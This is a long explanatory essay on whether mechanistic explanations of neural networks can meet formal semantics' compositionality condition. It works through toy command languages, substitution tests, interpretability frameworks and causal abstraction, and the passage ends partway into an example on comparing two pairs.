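# Can explanations of neural networks be compositional in the formal semanticist's sense?

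## What compositionality means in formal semantics

A language is compositional when the meaning of every complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how the grammar combines them. Most theories in formal semantics, the field between linguistics and logic that describes meaning mathematically, take compositionality as a working assumption. The logician Richard Montague gave the idea its modern form in 1970, as a condition relating an algebra of expressions to an algebra of meanings.

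Neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, come without a grammar of this kind. Engineers design the training, but the network learns its own way of doing the task. To explain how a trained network works, researchers describe what its parts do and try to account for the whole from those descriptions. Such an account sounds compositional in an everyday sense, but judging whether it can meet the semanticist's condition is harder and requires an exact statement of the condition and a few facts about networks.

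### Networks and explanations of them

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum (for instance, replacing negative sums with zero). The resulting list is the layer's activation for that input, and each position in the list is a neuron. The weights usually stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

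Training sets a neural network's weights. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) trained small networks to translate commands such as "jump thrice" into sequences of actions such as JUMP JUMP JUMP. One half of each network processed the command word by word and condensed it into a list of numbers, from which the other half produced the actions one at a time. The network that did best overall had two layers of 200 neurons in each half. In each of 100,000 trials, the training program presented a command with its correct action sequence, measured the network's error and adjusted the weights to reduce it. Nobody wrote a rule for "thrice" into these networks, so if one has such a rule, a researcher has to find it in the weights.

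A mechanistic explanation accounts for a network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and how they interact. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into three steps. Researchers decompose the network into simpler parts, describe what each part does and how it interacts with the others, and test these descriptions. When a description fails a test, they revise either the description or the decomposition.

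The decomposition is the least settled of these steps. Neurons and layers look like natural parts, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input, and some representations seem to extend over more than one layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) also treats the choice of parts as a core open problem. A semanticist who works on an artificial language has an easier task, because the grammar lists the parts in advance. Description can also reveal unexpected methods. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic) using Fourier transforms, which its investigators recognised only in retrospect.

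### Montague's condition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the condition as follows. Take the set E of all expressions of a language, simple and complex. Each syntactic rule F is an operation that takes a fixed number k of expressions and returns one expression. The operations are partial, which means that a rule may have no output for some inputs: a rule that joins a noun phrase to a verb phrase does nothing with two verb phrases. A meaning assignment m maps every expression to a member of a set M of meanings. The assignment m is compositional when for each rule F there is an operation G on meanings such that, whenever F applies to e1, …, ek,

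m(F(e1, …, ek)) = G(m(e1), …, m(ek)).

The left side is the meaning of the combined expression, and the right side is the result of combining the meanings of its parts. A map is a homomorphism if the two sides are always equal. In the encyclopedia's example, F joins "Caesar" and "conquered Gaul" into a sentence. The matching G takes the man Caesar and the set of people who conquered Gaul, and returns "true" if he is in the set.

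G takes only meanings as input, not the spelling of the words, the speaker's intentions or anything else. Zoltán Gendler Szabó (2008), in *The Case for Compositionality*, calls this restriction a tacit "that's all" clause. G is also fixed by the rule F, so every use of F goes with the same G. John Buridan's fourteenth-century forerunner of the principle lacked this dependence on the rule, since he took the meaning of a complex expression to be the sum of the meanings of its non-logical words. Pagin and Westerståhl, in *Compositionality I*, point out that summing cannot work, since "All A's are B's" and "All B's are A's" have the same words but different meanings.

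### A small command language

A cut-down relative of Lake and Baroni's command language is small enough to check completely. It has two verbs, "jump" and "look", and two rules. F_twice attaches "twice" to a single verb. F_then joins any two commands with "then". Meanings are sequences of actions, with m(jump) = JUMP and m(look) = LOOK. The matching operations on meanings are

- G_twice(x) = x x, which repeats a sequence;
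- G_then(x, y) = x y, which puts one sequence after another.

The meaning of "jump twice" is G_twice(JUMP) = JUMP JUMP. Applying F_then to "jump twice" and "look" gives "jump twice then look", so the meaning of the longer command is G_then(JUMP JUMP, LOOK) = JUMP JUMP LOOK. The meaning of every command in the language can be computed this way, including the infinitely many that F_then can build.

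The operations need not follow the order of the words. Lake and Baroni's own language, which has 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 commands, also contains "after", and in it "jump after walk" means WALK JUMP. Restricting "twice" to single verbs prevents ambiguity. Without the restriction, "jump then look twice" would have two derivations, one meaning JUMP LOOK LOOK and the other JUMP LOOK JUMP LOOK, and m would have no single value for the string. Pagin and Westerståhl deal with such ambiguity by assigning meanings to derivations instead of strings.

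Now add a third verb, "leap", which also means JUMP, and let "leap twice" mean a single JUMP. Nothing else changes. The condition then demands two things of G_twice:

- from "jump twice": G_twice(JUMP) = m(jump twice) = JUMP JUMP;
- from "leap twice": G_twice(JUMP) = m(leap twice) = JUMP.

An operation has one output for each input, so no G_twice exists. Allowing more complicated operations would not help, because the two demands contradict each other.

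A defender of compositionality could still redescribe the language so that it is compositional. They could say that "leap" means more than JUMP, for example the action together with an instruction against repeating it. They could also say that "leap twice" comes from its own rule, which only looks like F_twice, or that it is an idiom, a single vocabulary item containing a space, as some linguists say of "kick the bucket". Each proposal needs independent support. The Stanford Encyclopedia, for instance, calls treating idioms as single words question-begging unless there are non-semantic grounds for it. Mathematics alone can't rule out such redescriptions, since Zadrozny (1995), in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved that any semantics can be encoded as a compositional one. The "leap" example therefore shows only that a particular grammar with a particular set of meanings is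 not compositional.

### The substitution test

The problem with "leap" can also be described without G, using the substitution test. The test requires that replacing a part with another of the same meaning leave the meaning of the whole unchanged. If "sweats" and "perspires" are synonyms, for example, "Sally sweats" must mean the same as "Sally perspires". "Jump" and "leap" fail the test because they have the same meaning, yet exchanging one for the other in "jump twice" changed the meaning of the whole. The test is convenient for checking a real language, because one pair of synonyms that fails it is enough to refute compositionality.

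Passing the substitution test everywhere is equivalent to Montague's condition, provided that every part of a meaningful expression is itself meaningful. Pagin and Westerståhl give the proof. If every F has its G, swapping immediate parts for synonyms doesn't change the inputs to G, so the output stays the same. For parts buried deeper, the same reasoning applies one level at a time, working upward. Conversely, if the test never fails, we can construct G. For given meanings m1, …, mk, we choose expressions that have those meanings and that F can combine into something meaningful, and define G(m1, …, mk) as the meaning of the result. Where no such expressions exist, G is undefined. The substitution test guarantees that any other choice of expressions would give the same result. The construction fails when the language includes "leap", because choosing "jump" gives a different value for G_twice(JUMP)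 than choosing "leap".

The requirement that each part have a meaning is easy to overlook. In programming languages, a[7] refers to the seventh cell of a stored series named a. Janssen, in *Compositionality*, describes a common way of interpreting such languages that uses only memory cells and their contents. Under this interpretation, a[7] has a value but a alone has none, so Montague's equation cannot be written for a[7]. Letting a mean a function from numbers to cells solves the problem. Explanations of networks can have the same problem when they isolate a part whose own contribution cannot be specified.

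The logician Wilfrid Hodges proved in 2001 that swapping one part at a time is as strong a test as swapping several at once if synonyms can always replace each other without producing nonsense. This condition is called Husserl's principle, after the philosopher Edmund Husserl. Hodges uses "fast asleep" to show what can happen without it. Replacing both words gives "deeply sleeping", which is fine, but replacing only one gives "fast sleeping" or "deeply asleep". If those count as meaningless, single swaps can't lead from one good phrase to the other, so a test that uses only single swaps would miss a difference in meaning between them. English probably violates the principle. "Likely" and "probable" mean much the same, but "Jacques is likely to leave" is good English and "Jacques is probable to leave" arguably is not.

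The test also can't detect odd meanings where there are no synonyms. If "leap" had meant a new action LEAP, "leap twice" could have meant LOOK and still passed, because G_twice would just map LEAP to LOOK. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* illustrates this with French sentences that pass even though it assigns them unrelated English meanings at random. Hodges stressed in *Compositionality is not the problem* (1998) that the principle concerns only when two expressions share a meaning, not what that meaning is.

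### Local and global compositionality

Montague's condition lets G use only the meanings of the immediate parts, the parts that the last rule combined. Semanticists call this local compositionality. Global compositionality is a weaker condition that lets the meaning of the whole depend on the entire derivation, including the individual words and every rule applied.

A language can be globally but not locally compositional when a simple expression and a complex one are synonyms. Go back to the command language without "leap" and add a verb "bounce" that means JUMP JUMP, the same as "jump twice". Suppose that "jump twice then look" still means JUMP JUMP LOOK but "bounce then look" means JUMP JUMP LOOK LOOK. Local compositionality fails because G_then would need two values for the inputs JUMP JUMP and LOOK. Global compositionality holds because it allows meaning to depend on the whole derivation,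 and the two commands have different derivations. The "leap" language fails both conditions because "jump twice" and "leap twice" have the same derivation except for their verbs, which are synonyms.

In English, "biblioklepts" means book thieves, but "Carla believes that biblioklepts steal" may seem true while "Carla believes that book thieves steal" seems false. If the two nouns are synonyms and both judgements are right, belief reports violate the local condition but not the global one.

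Linguists nonetheless prefer the local version. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, if "the kitten ate the treat" and "the treat was eaten by the kitten" have the same meaning, then under this version no later operation can depend on which noun was the subject. Pagin and Westerståhl observe that under the weakest version, which lacks this restriction, the effect of a complex construction cannot be predicted from the simpler constructions inside it, so a learner would have to master infinitely many constructions one by one. An explanation of a network that was compositional only in this weak sense would have a similar defect, since knowing how two parts combine would not be enough to predict what the pair does inside something larger.

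### Why context is not a counterexample

Many expressions convey different things on different occasions. "I conquered Gaul" is true when Caesar says it and false when Cicero does. Philosophers therefore distinguish an expression's standing meaning, which competent speakers know in advance, from its occasion meaning, which depends on who says it, when and where.

Standing meanings can account for this variation. Janssen's example is "the Queen of Holland", which picks out different women at different times. Its meaning can be a fixed function from times to persons. Similarly, the expression x + 1 in a programming language denotes 8 when the computer has stored 7 for x, and its meaning is a function from memory states to numbers. If we add to the command language a verb "repeat", which stands for the last action performed before the command began, every meaning becomes a function from past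 actions to sequences. The functions for "jump" and "look" are constant. The equation still holds, with G_twice now turning a function f into the function that returns f(c) f(c) in each context c.

For occasion meanings the condition has to mention the context c:

m(F(e1, …, ek), c) = G(m(e1, c), …, m(ek, c)).

A counterexample must be an expression whose occasion meaning changes between contexts while the occasion meanings of all its parts stay the same. The 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that the usual cases don't show that the parts' meanings stay the same. Cutting grass is a different activity from cutting a cake, as the philosopher John Searle observed, but this may mean only that "cut" varies in occasion meaning. Charles Travis gives a harder case, a brown maple leaf that someone has painted green. "This leaf is green" seems true if the speaker is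 sorting leaves for decoration and false if the speaker is identifying the tree. A defender can reply that the occasion meaning of "green" varies, but has to argue for this. "It rains" raises a different problem, because its meaning depends on a place and neither "it" nor "rains" obviously refers to one. Pagin and Westerståhl describe a weaker condition for such cases, in which G takes the context as an additional input.

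Whether two expressions are synonyms can depend on which of the two levels of meaning is used. When Janssen wrote, "the Queen of Holland" and "Beatrix" referred to the same person. But replacing the first with the second in "In 1910 the Queen of Holland was married to Prince Hendrik" makes a true sentence false, because the queen in 1910 was Wilhelmina. If meanings are persons, the two expressions are synonyms and the substitution test fails. If meanings are functions from times to persons, they were never synonyms, so the test doesn't apply to them. Similarly, a network isn't non-compositional just because its activation for a word changes with the surrounding text. One would first have to say which level of meaning the activation represents, and whether the variation in the whole comes from variation in the parts.

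### Productivity and systematicity

The best-known arguments that human languages are compositional are based on two abilities of speakers. The first is understanding sentences they have never encountered before, which linguists call productivity. The second is systematicity, the tendency of a system that can process some combinations of parts to process their recombinations too. For example, people who understand "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" can generally also understand "the dog is awake". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based their 1988 case against neural networks as models of the mind on systematicity. Compositionality would explain both abilities, because knowing the words and the rules for combining them would be enough to understand the new sentences. This is an inference to the best explanation, so it weakens if another explanation accounts for the abilities equally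 well.

Productivity and systematicity can be explained without compositionality. An interpreter for the "leap" language could follow the instruction "for a verb with 'twice', repeat the verb's meaning, unless the verb is 'leap'". This short instruction covers any number of new commands, including recombinations of familiar ones. The language is therefore productive and systematic, but as shown above, it is not compositional, because the interpreter looks at the word as well as its meaning. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer has made this kind of objection to the argument from productivity. Compositionality also doesn't guarantee that people can understand new sentences. A language without synonyms whose sentences had random meanings would satisfy Montague's condition, but nobody could work out what a new sentence meant.

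Chess notation may be a real example of a notation that is not compositional. Nb5 records a knight's move to the square b5 without saying which knight moves or from where. A reader who knows the starting position and has followed the game can work out the rest, even in a game they have never seen before. If Nb5 means a particular move, its parts and their arrangement do not determine its meaning. The notation can still be treated as compositional, for instance by letting Nb5 mean only that some knight moves to b5.

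Systematicity also has limits. Probably not everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch". Even when speakers do understand a new combination, the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, they might be drawing on the meanings of whole sentences they already know as well as on the words in the new one. Whether these abilities require compositionality is a practical question because large language models handle new sentences fluently. If they turned out to do so without anything like a compositional semantics, the inference from productivity to compositionality would be much weaker.

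The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes three claims. Outcome compositionality means only that the system's input-output behaviour looks compositional. State compositionality means that an analyst can give the structure a compositional analysis, whether or not the system uses it. Process compositionality means that the system carries out computations corresponding to the analysis. A network that answers every command in a test correctly has outcome compositionality on that test, but it might produce those answers using an internal counterpart of G_twice or a large stock of memorised cases. A mechanistic explanation in which the network applies the rule for "twice" is a claim about process, and correct answers alone cannot establish it.

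## What counts as syntax and as meaning in an explanation of a network

Montague's condition requires expressions, rules that combine them, and meanings. For a neural network, the expressions could be its input sentences or the pieces of the network itself. Researchers use "compositional" in both cases, but neither kind of compositionality implies the other.

When the expressions are input sentences, their meanings are the activations the network computes for them. A network is compositional over inputs if each grammatical rule has a matching operation that computes a phrase's activations from those of its parts. When the expressions are components, such as layers or groups of neurons, the rules are the ways of connecting them, and the meanings are researchers' explanations of them. An explanation is compositional over components if the explanation of several connected components follows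 from the explanation of each one and how they connect.

| | Over inputs | Over components |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions | words and phrases | layers, neurons or other parts of the network |
| Rules | the grammar of the input language | the wiring of the network |
| Meanings | activations | explanations |
| Substitution test | swapping words with the same activation must not change the activation for the phrase | swapping components with the same explanation must not change the explanation of the whole |

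### A network that looks everything up

The "leap" language from the previous section shows that one of the two properties can hold without the other. Six of its commands are "jump", "look" and "leap", each alone and each followed by "twice". A network could memorise all six with a first layer of six neurons, each active for exactly one command. The weights leading out of each neuron would store that command's action sequence, so the second layer's activation would encode the right sequence.

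The first layer of this network identifies the command, and the second retrieves the stored sequence. This short explanation covers the network completely, and anyone with the table of commands and sequences can predict both layers' activations for every command. Connecting the two steps explains the whole network, so the explanation is compositional over components.

The network is not compositional over inputs. "Jump" and "leap" produce the same activation in the second layer, but "jump twice" and "leap twice" produce different ones, so no function G_twice can map the activation for a command to the activation for that command followed by "twice". Such a function exists in the first layer, but only because no two commands share an activation there, so no command can be substituted for another with the same activation.

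If we change one entry in the table so that "leap twice" also means JUMP JUMP, the second layer becomes compositional over inputs, but the network still looks everything up and no part of it applies a rule for "twice". Compositional activations therefore don't show that a network uses a rule. They also don't guarantee that we can explain its components, since a trained network could process every command correctly with neurons that nobody can describe.

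In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithful explanation. A behaviourally faithful explanation produces the same outputs as the network. An explanatorily faithful one also matches the network's intermediate steps, layer by layer. The lookup explanation is faithful in both ways. They accept that some networks have memorised answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics, and that an accurate account of such a network may reveal little about how it generalises. A faithful explanation that is compositional over components may therefore show that the network lacks the rule a semanticist hoped to find.

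### From wiring to explanations

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) is the most explicit attempt to define compositional explanations of networks. They treat decomposing a network into parts as choosing a syntax. They argue that if researchers divide the network in the wrong places, correct descriptions of each part may still not combine into an account of the whole.

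Their syntax is a wiring diagram, in which boxes stand for components and wires for the data passing between them. The semantics consists of the functions that the boxes have learned, such as multiplication by a particular table of weights. A map written · assigns each diagram its function. If the output of box f feeds into box g, then

g ∘ f = g ∘ f,

where ∘ means "after".

This equation has the form of Montague's condition. Diagrams are the expressions, functions are the meanings, and the operation G runs one function after another. But every network satisfies the equation, however it is divided into parts, because running a network means running its parts in order. A table of weights also gives a component a precise meaning, but it is no easier to understand than the component itself.

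Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a collection H of terms that people can understand, with two maps into it. I_S assigns explanations to the components in the diagram, and I_C assigns explanations to functions. Together they form a compositional interpretation if

I_S = I_C ∘ ·.

Explaining a component directly must give the same result as finding its function and then explaining the function. In the lookup network, for example, if I_S assigns the label "retrieves the stored sequence" to the second layer, I_C must assign the same label to the function that the layer's weights compute. Under this equation, a label can't depend only on a component's position. If two neurons read the same inputs and compute the same function, a researcher can't call one a verb detector and the other a noun detector.

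An interpretation can satisfy the equation and still be useless. Labelling every component "a mathematical function" is, as Gauderis and colleagues put it, "valid but trivial". To exclude such cases they require compositional faithfulness. There must be a reconstruction map I_C* that turns explanations back into functions, and for every component f that the interpretation explains, the reconstructed function must be close to the real one:

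d(f, I_C*(I_S(f))) ≤ ε.

Here d measures the distance between two functions, and ε is the largest distance the researcher will accept. The researcher also chooses d, which might compare outputs only on typical inputs, or on inputs that an experimenter has altered. If the label "a mathematical function" covers two very different components, it fails for small ε, because I_C* maps each label to only one function. "Retrieves the stored sequence" fails for the same reason unless the explanation includes the table.

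A faithful explanation of a memorising network therefore has to be long, and the framework measures this. The description length of an explanation has two parts. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to write down the diagram D and the function of each box:

L_rep(M) = L(D) + Σ L(f),

where M is the network together with its diagram and the sum runs over the boxes. Interpretation complexity, L_int, is the number of bits needed to describe how those functions correspond to human terms. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the sum of L_rep and L_int is an upper bound on the length of the explanation itself.

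Researchers can shorten L_rep by redrawing the diagram while keeping the network's overall function the same. If the new diagram needs no more bits than the old one, the change is a compressive refinement. The paper's example is an imaginary classifier that takes 64 input features and recognises two animals and two colours, at 8 bits per weight and 16 bits per box or wire. Drawn as a single box, it takes 2,096 bits. A diagram with separate boxes for animals and colours takes 1,824 bits, but it includes a connection that carries an unused intermediate result from the animal pathway to the colour box. Deleting that connection removes eight weights and one wire, which reduces the total to 1,744 bits.

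A shorter diagram may have boxes that are harder to understand. The parsimony criterion compares the two effects. Writing M′ for the redrawn network, the total description length does not increase exactly when

L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′) − L_int(M).

In other words, the bits saved on the diagram must at least cover any extra bits needed to interpret it. This follows from the definition of the total. The criterion is hard to apply in practice because L_int depends on what the interpreter already knows, and the paper gives no way to measure L_int. Gauderis and colleagues show that compression always satisfies the criterion if the code ranks networks by how easy they are to interpret, but finding such a code requires knowing what people find easy to interpret. Since the total is only an upper bound, lowering it doesn't guarantee a shorter explanation.

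No experiment supports the framework so far. The paper consists of definitions, proofs and the classifier calculation, which assumes that deleting the connection doesn't make interpretation harder. The paper cites other groups' findings that compressed networks are often easier to interpret, which makes the general idea plausible but doesn't test the equation or the criterion.

They also use the framework to sort existing methods by how closely their diagrams follow the original network. Researchers who study attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, keep the architecture's diagram. Transcoders are simpler substitutes for individual layers, and each has to match the layer it replaces. Attribution graphs have to match only the behaviour of the whole network, so a node may not correspond to any single component of the original.

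### Whether the explanations combine

A semanticist would ask for an operation that takes the explanations of f and g and returns the explanation of g ∘ f. The equation I_S = I_C ∘ · does not supply one. If I_C is any labelling of functions, and I_S gives each component the label of its function, the equation holds even if the label of g ∘ f can't be worked out from the labels of f and g.

Labels can be true of every function and still not be compositional. Let f1 add 1 to a whole number, let f2 add 2, and let g test whether a number is even. Suppose f1 and f2 are both labeled "adds a small number" and g is labeled "tests for evenness". Running f1 and then g gives "yes" for odd inputs, so the label of the whole is "tests for oddness". Running f2 and then g gives "yes" for even inputs, so the label of that whole is "tests for evenness". Every label is true and depends only on the function,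 so the equation holds. But the parts have the same labels in both cases and the wholes have different ones, so an operation that took the labels of the parts to the label of the whole would need two values for the same inputs. G_twice failed in the "leap" language for the same reason.

This could not happen if I_S and I_C preserved composition as · does. Gauderis and colleagues describe such maps as the ideal, but in a footnote they allow partial maps, because researchers have not yet explained every component. Leaving gaps is reasonable, and a semanticist's operations are partial too. But a definition can still require partial maps to preserve composition wherever they have values, and the relaxed definition does not state that requirement.

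The equation also fails to distinguish mechanisms that produce the same behaviour, although Gauderis and colleagues write, in an extended abstract for a workshop on computational creativity, that it rules out "just-so stories that fit behaviour alone". Suppose one network memorises its answers, another applies a rule, and both compute the same function. I_C gives that function a single explanation, so I_S must give both networks, taken as wholes, that same explanation. Only the explanations of their parts can differ, and the label "a mathematical function" satisfies the equation for those parts.

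Compositional faithfulness helps more. If ε is 0, every explanation determines its function exactly, and an operation on explanations does exist. For an explanation a of f and an explanation b of g, it is

G(a, b) = I_C(I_C*(b) ∘ I_C*(a)).

This operation turns both explanations back into functions, runs one after the other and explains the result. It meets Montague's condition wherever I_C has an explanation for the combined function. But it combines only the functions, so it is little use to someone who understands the explanations but can't work with the functions. The operation can also go wrong when the tolerance is positive. Suppose I_C* turns "adds a small number" into adding 1. That is exactly right for f1 and off by 1 for f2, so both pass when ε is 1. Yet the reconstruction of f2 followed by g gives the wrong answer for every input.

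The definition comes from Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (explainable AI). In their version, H is only a list of types and named processes, with no rules for combining them. In one example, a model predicts how slippery the ground outside a house will be. Its variables have labels such as "season", "rain" and "wetness", and the component that takes a season and returns an amount of rain is labelled "average rainfall". The paper discusses giving meanings to the connections as well, which would extend the interpretation from single components to whole diagrams, but only informally in a footnote.

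Tull and colleagues write that compositional structure "underlies, but doesn't imply, interpretability". They treat an interpretation as extra data that someone has to add to a diagram. One can draw a diagram of a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, without knowing what any attention head does. They also treat size as separate from interpretability. A huge rule-based model counts as interpretable if every variable and process in it has a meaning, so a lookup table with a million readable entries would count too. The same table would score poorly under the description-length measure.

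Tull and colleagues describe one kind of explanation whose parts combine. Suppose a model of stories satisfies an equation by which, if one thing is in or with another, asking where the first is amounts to naming the second. Given a story in which Alice is with Bob and Bob is in the garden, one can replace parts of the diagram with equal parts until it reads "garden". Each step uses only components with a known meaning, so the derivation itself explains the answer. The examples are toys, however, and they expect typical AI models to offer no interesting explanations of this kind, because these models lack suitable interpreted parts.

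### Explanations that can be run

Another way to make explanations combine is to require that they be runnable, like a program. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, take the explanation to be a second, simpler model with components of its own. A map τ translates the network's values into the values of the simpler model. Each component c of the simpler model corresponds to a piece π(c) of the network, and the two must satisfy

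c ∘ τ = τ ∘ π(c).

Translating first and then running the explanation's step must give the same result as running the piece of the network and then translating. If two consecutive steps c1 and c2 both satisfy this, so does their combination:

c2 ∘ c1 ∘ τ = c2 ∘ τ ∘ π(c1) = τ ∘ π(c2) ∘ π(c1).

The same reasoning extends to chains of any length.

In the arithmetic example, τ could keep only whether a number is odd or even. The explanation of f1 is then "switches between odd and even", the explanation of f2 is "leaves odd and even unchanged", and g reads off the result. These explanations leave out as much detail as "adds a small number" did, but they give the right answer when combined. A simplified explanation can therefore still be compositional, as long as it keeps the information later steps need.

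The requirement is stricter than ordinary causal abstraction, which compares the effects of matching interventions on the two models but doesn't require every component to match. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical examples meet the stricter requirement.

A person could also run the explanation in their head. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) proposes a condition called inference equivariance. A user translates the model's input into familiar terms and predicts the output, and the prediction has to match the model's translated output. The user's inference is then a real operation on the explanation side. But the condition covers the model as a whole, and Barbiero and colleagues consider it necessary but not sufficient, because a user might predict the outputs without understanding how the model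 produces them. It also can't be checked exhaustively except on tiny inputs, since there are about 10^30 possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels. Gauderis and colleagues say that their interpretations satisfy inference equivariance because they preserve composition, so the claim depends on the requirement that their footnote relaxes.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, turned requirements of this sort into tests and ran them on trained networks. Their explanations are programs with one step for each component in a chosen decomposition of the network. A function α translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and a function γ translates symbols back into activations. There are four axioms, each of which must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for a random input:

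- **Prefix equivalence:** running the program from the start through step i gives the same symbols as running the network to the same point and applying α.
- **Component equivalence:** the symbols also match when the program performs only step i, starting from the network's own activation.
- **Prefix replaceability:** the network's output stays the same when the program performs all steps up to i, γ translates the result and the network finishes the computation.
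- **Component replaceability:** the output also stays the same when the program replaces only step i.

The prefix axioms test whether explanations of single steps still work when run together. Checking each step separately is not enough because small errors can accumulate.

The main case study is a small transformer that Palumbo and colleagues trained to solve 2-SAT, a standard problem in logic. The input is a list of clauses such as "x0 or not x1", and the network has to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Each problem has ten clauses and uses at most five variables, which can be assigned in at most 32 ways. The trained network answered 99.76% of test problems correctly.

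The researchers concluded that the first half of the network works as a parser, which collects the two parts of each clause in one place. The second half works as an evaluator and contains 34 relevant neurons. Each of these neurons responds to formulas that particular assignments make true, and strong activity in any one of them is enough to make the network output "satisfiable".

Whether the parser passed prefix equivalence depended on what counted as the same meaning, as well as on the network. If "A or B" and "B or A" count as the same clause, the program matches the network on every test formula. If order matters, the estimated failure rate is about 85%. Treating the two clauses as the same is sensible, because order makes no difference in logic and little difference to the rest of the network.

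Palumbo and colleagues compared two explanations of the evaluator. The simpler one gives each neuron a list of assignments and predicts that the neuron is active if any of them makes the formula true. The other uses decision trees, which account for the assignments that make a neuron less active. The table shows upper estimates of how often each explanation failed.

| Explanation of the evaluator | Wrong about which neurons are active | Changes the network's answer when it replaces the computation |
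|---|---|---|
| Lists of assignments | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

The decision trees describe the neurons more accurately than the lists do but match the network's answers less often, so behavioural and explanatory faithfulness favour different explanations. This may be because checking a complete list of assignments is a correct way to solve 2-SAT. The network is right 99.76% of the time, so any correct program would agree with it that often, whatever happens inside the network. The low figures for replacement also depend on how γ translates symbols back into activations. It sets each active neuron to 2, although any value above 0.5 counts as active. Without this boost, replacement changed about 13.5% of answers for the lists and 24.9% for the decision trees.

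Palumbo and colleagues also tested the known explanation of the network that performs clock arithmetic with Fourier transforms. Its middle step produces continuous values, so they had to decide when two values count as the same. When they rounded to one decimal place, the explanation failed the equivalence axioms at this step, with an ε of 1. When they counted two states as the same if both affected everything downstream identically, the explanation matched perfectly. They acknowledge that this more generous standard limits how much they can learn from the axioms about the network's internal behaviour.

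### A model built from grammar

An ordinary network has the same wiring for every sentence, which is why compositionality can hold over inputs without holding over components, or the reverse. Some models instead get their wiring from the sentence. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) studies one such design, DisCoCirc. Each word has its own trainable component, and the grammar of a text determines how the components connect, so the syntax of the input is also the syntax of the model.

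Duneau calls a model syntactically compositional if it has such an explicit decomposition, so that researchers can run fragments of it separately. A model is semantically compositional if the function it computes could be decomposed in this way, even if nobody knows how. An ordinary network that behaves as if it followed a grammar could be semantically compositional without being syntactically compositional. Both properties depend on the choice of syntax, and Duneau warns that a bad choice makes them vacuous.

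The experiments used short stories in which people move between places and pick up or drop objects. The models had to answer yes-or-no questions such as "Is Andrew in the park?" Some models used ordinary neural networks as components, and others used quantum circuits, which Duneau simulated on conventional hardware. Separate tests covered longer stories (productivity), synonyms (substitutivity) and new combinations of familiar parts (systematicity). The score for each test was

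(1 − 2 × drop) × training accuracy,

where the drop is the fall in accuracy from the training examples to the test examples.

Both kinds of model scored about 0.52 for productivity and 0.65 for substitutivity. For systematicity, the neural models reached at most 0.5 and the quantum models exceeded 0.6. These results are modest, because a model that guessed on every question would score 0.5, since its accuracy would not drop. In the productivity and substitutivity tests, accuracy fell from 0.9–0.97 in training to 0.7–0.8 on the test examples. So wiring that follows the grammar did not ensure that the components learned meanings that worked in new stories.

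The explicit structure helped explain the failures. Duneau examined the parts of one of the quantum models and compared fragments of stories, such as a single sentence in which Andrew goes to the park. The model had grouped most synonyms together, but it was poor at distinguishing who had entered a place and when. It had learned to answer something closer to "Is somebody in the park?" This explains its difficulty with longer stories, which tend to mention more people in the place in question. When someone else was there, the model tended to answer incorrectly, most often with "yes". The analysis of fragments identified which whole stories the model would get wrong, though this was a small model whose parts Duneau knew in advance.

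## How interventions test whether an algorithm describes a network

A network and an algorithm can give the same answers but compute them differently. To test whether the network works as the algorithm does, researchers change a value inside the network and check whether the output changes as it would after the matching change in the algorithm. Causal abstraction, the theory behind these experiments, treats the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a function that computes its value from other variables. An intervention overrides some of these functions, for instance by fixing a neuron's value at 1.

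Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the theory to define what it means for a system to implement an algorithm. Let L be the low-level model, here the network, and let H be the high-level model, the algorithm. As in Lorenz and Tull's condition, τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and a second map, ω, does the same for interventions. L_i is the network with intervention i in place, and Run gives the values of all variables at the end of the computation. The basic condition is that

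τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in a chosen set. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm with it.

### Comparison with Montague's condition

Montague's equation has the same form. The map τ corresponds to the meaning assignment m, the intervention i to a syntactic rule F, and ω(i) to the matching operation G. The substitution test also has a counterpart. If τ translates two activations of the same neurons into the same value, replacing one with the other must not change the translated result.

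Causal abstraction preserves the effects of interventions, whereas Montague's condition preserves the rules of a grammar. The equation for causal abstraction has no terms for phrases or for how a network builds the activation for a phrase from those of its words. The algorithm could be a lookup table. It could even have only an input and an output, in which case it is an abstraction of every network that gives the right answers.

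Causal abstraction is evidence of compositional processing only if the algorithm is itself compositional. Zur's *Nested Hierarchical Structure with MQNLI* sets up such a test for inferences between sentences with several quantifiers (words such as "every"). Its algorithm works out the answer by semantic composition, and the experiment checks whether trained models use the same structure.

### A network that compares two pairs

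Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task from psychology. Given two pairs of objects, the subject has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but pigeons and other primates have not shown that they can.

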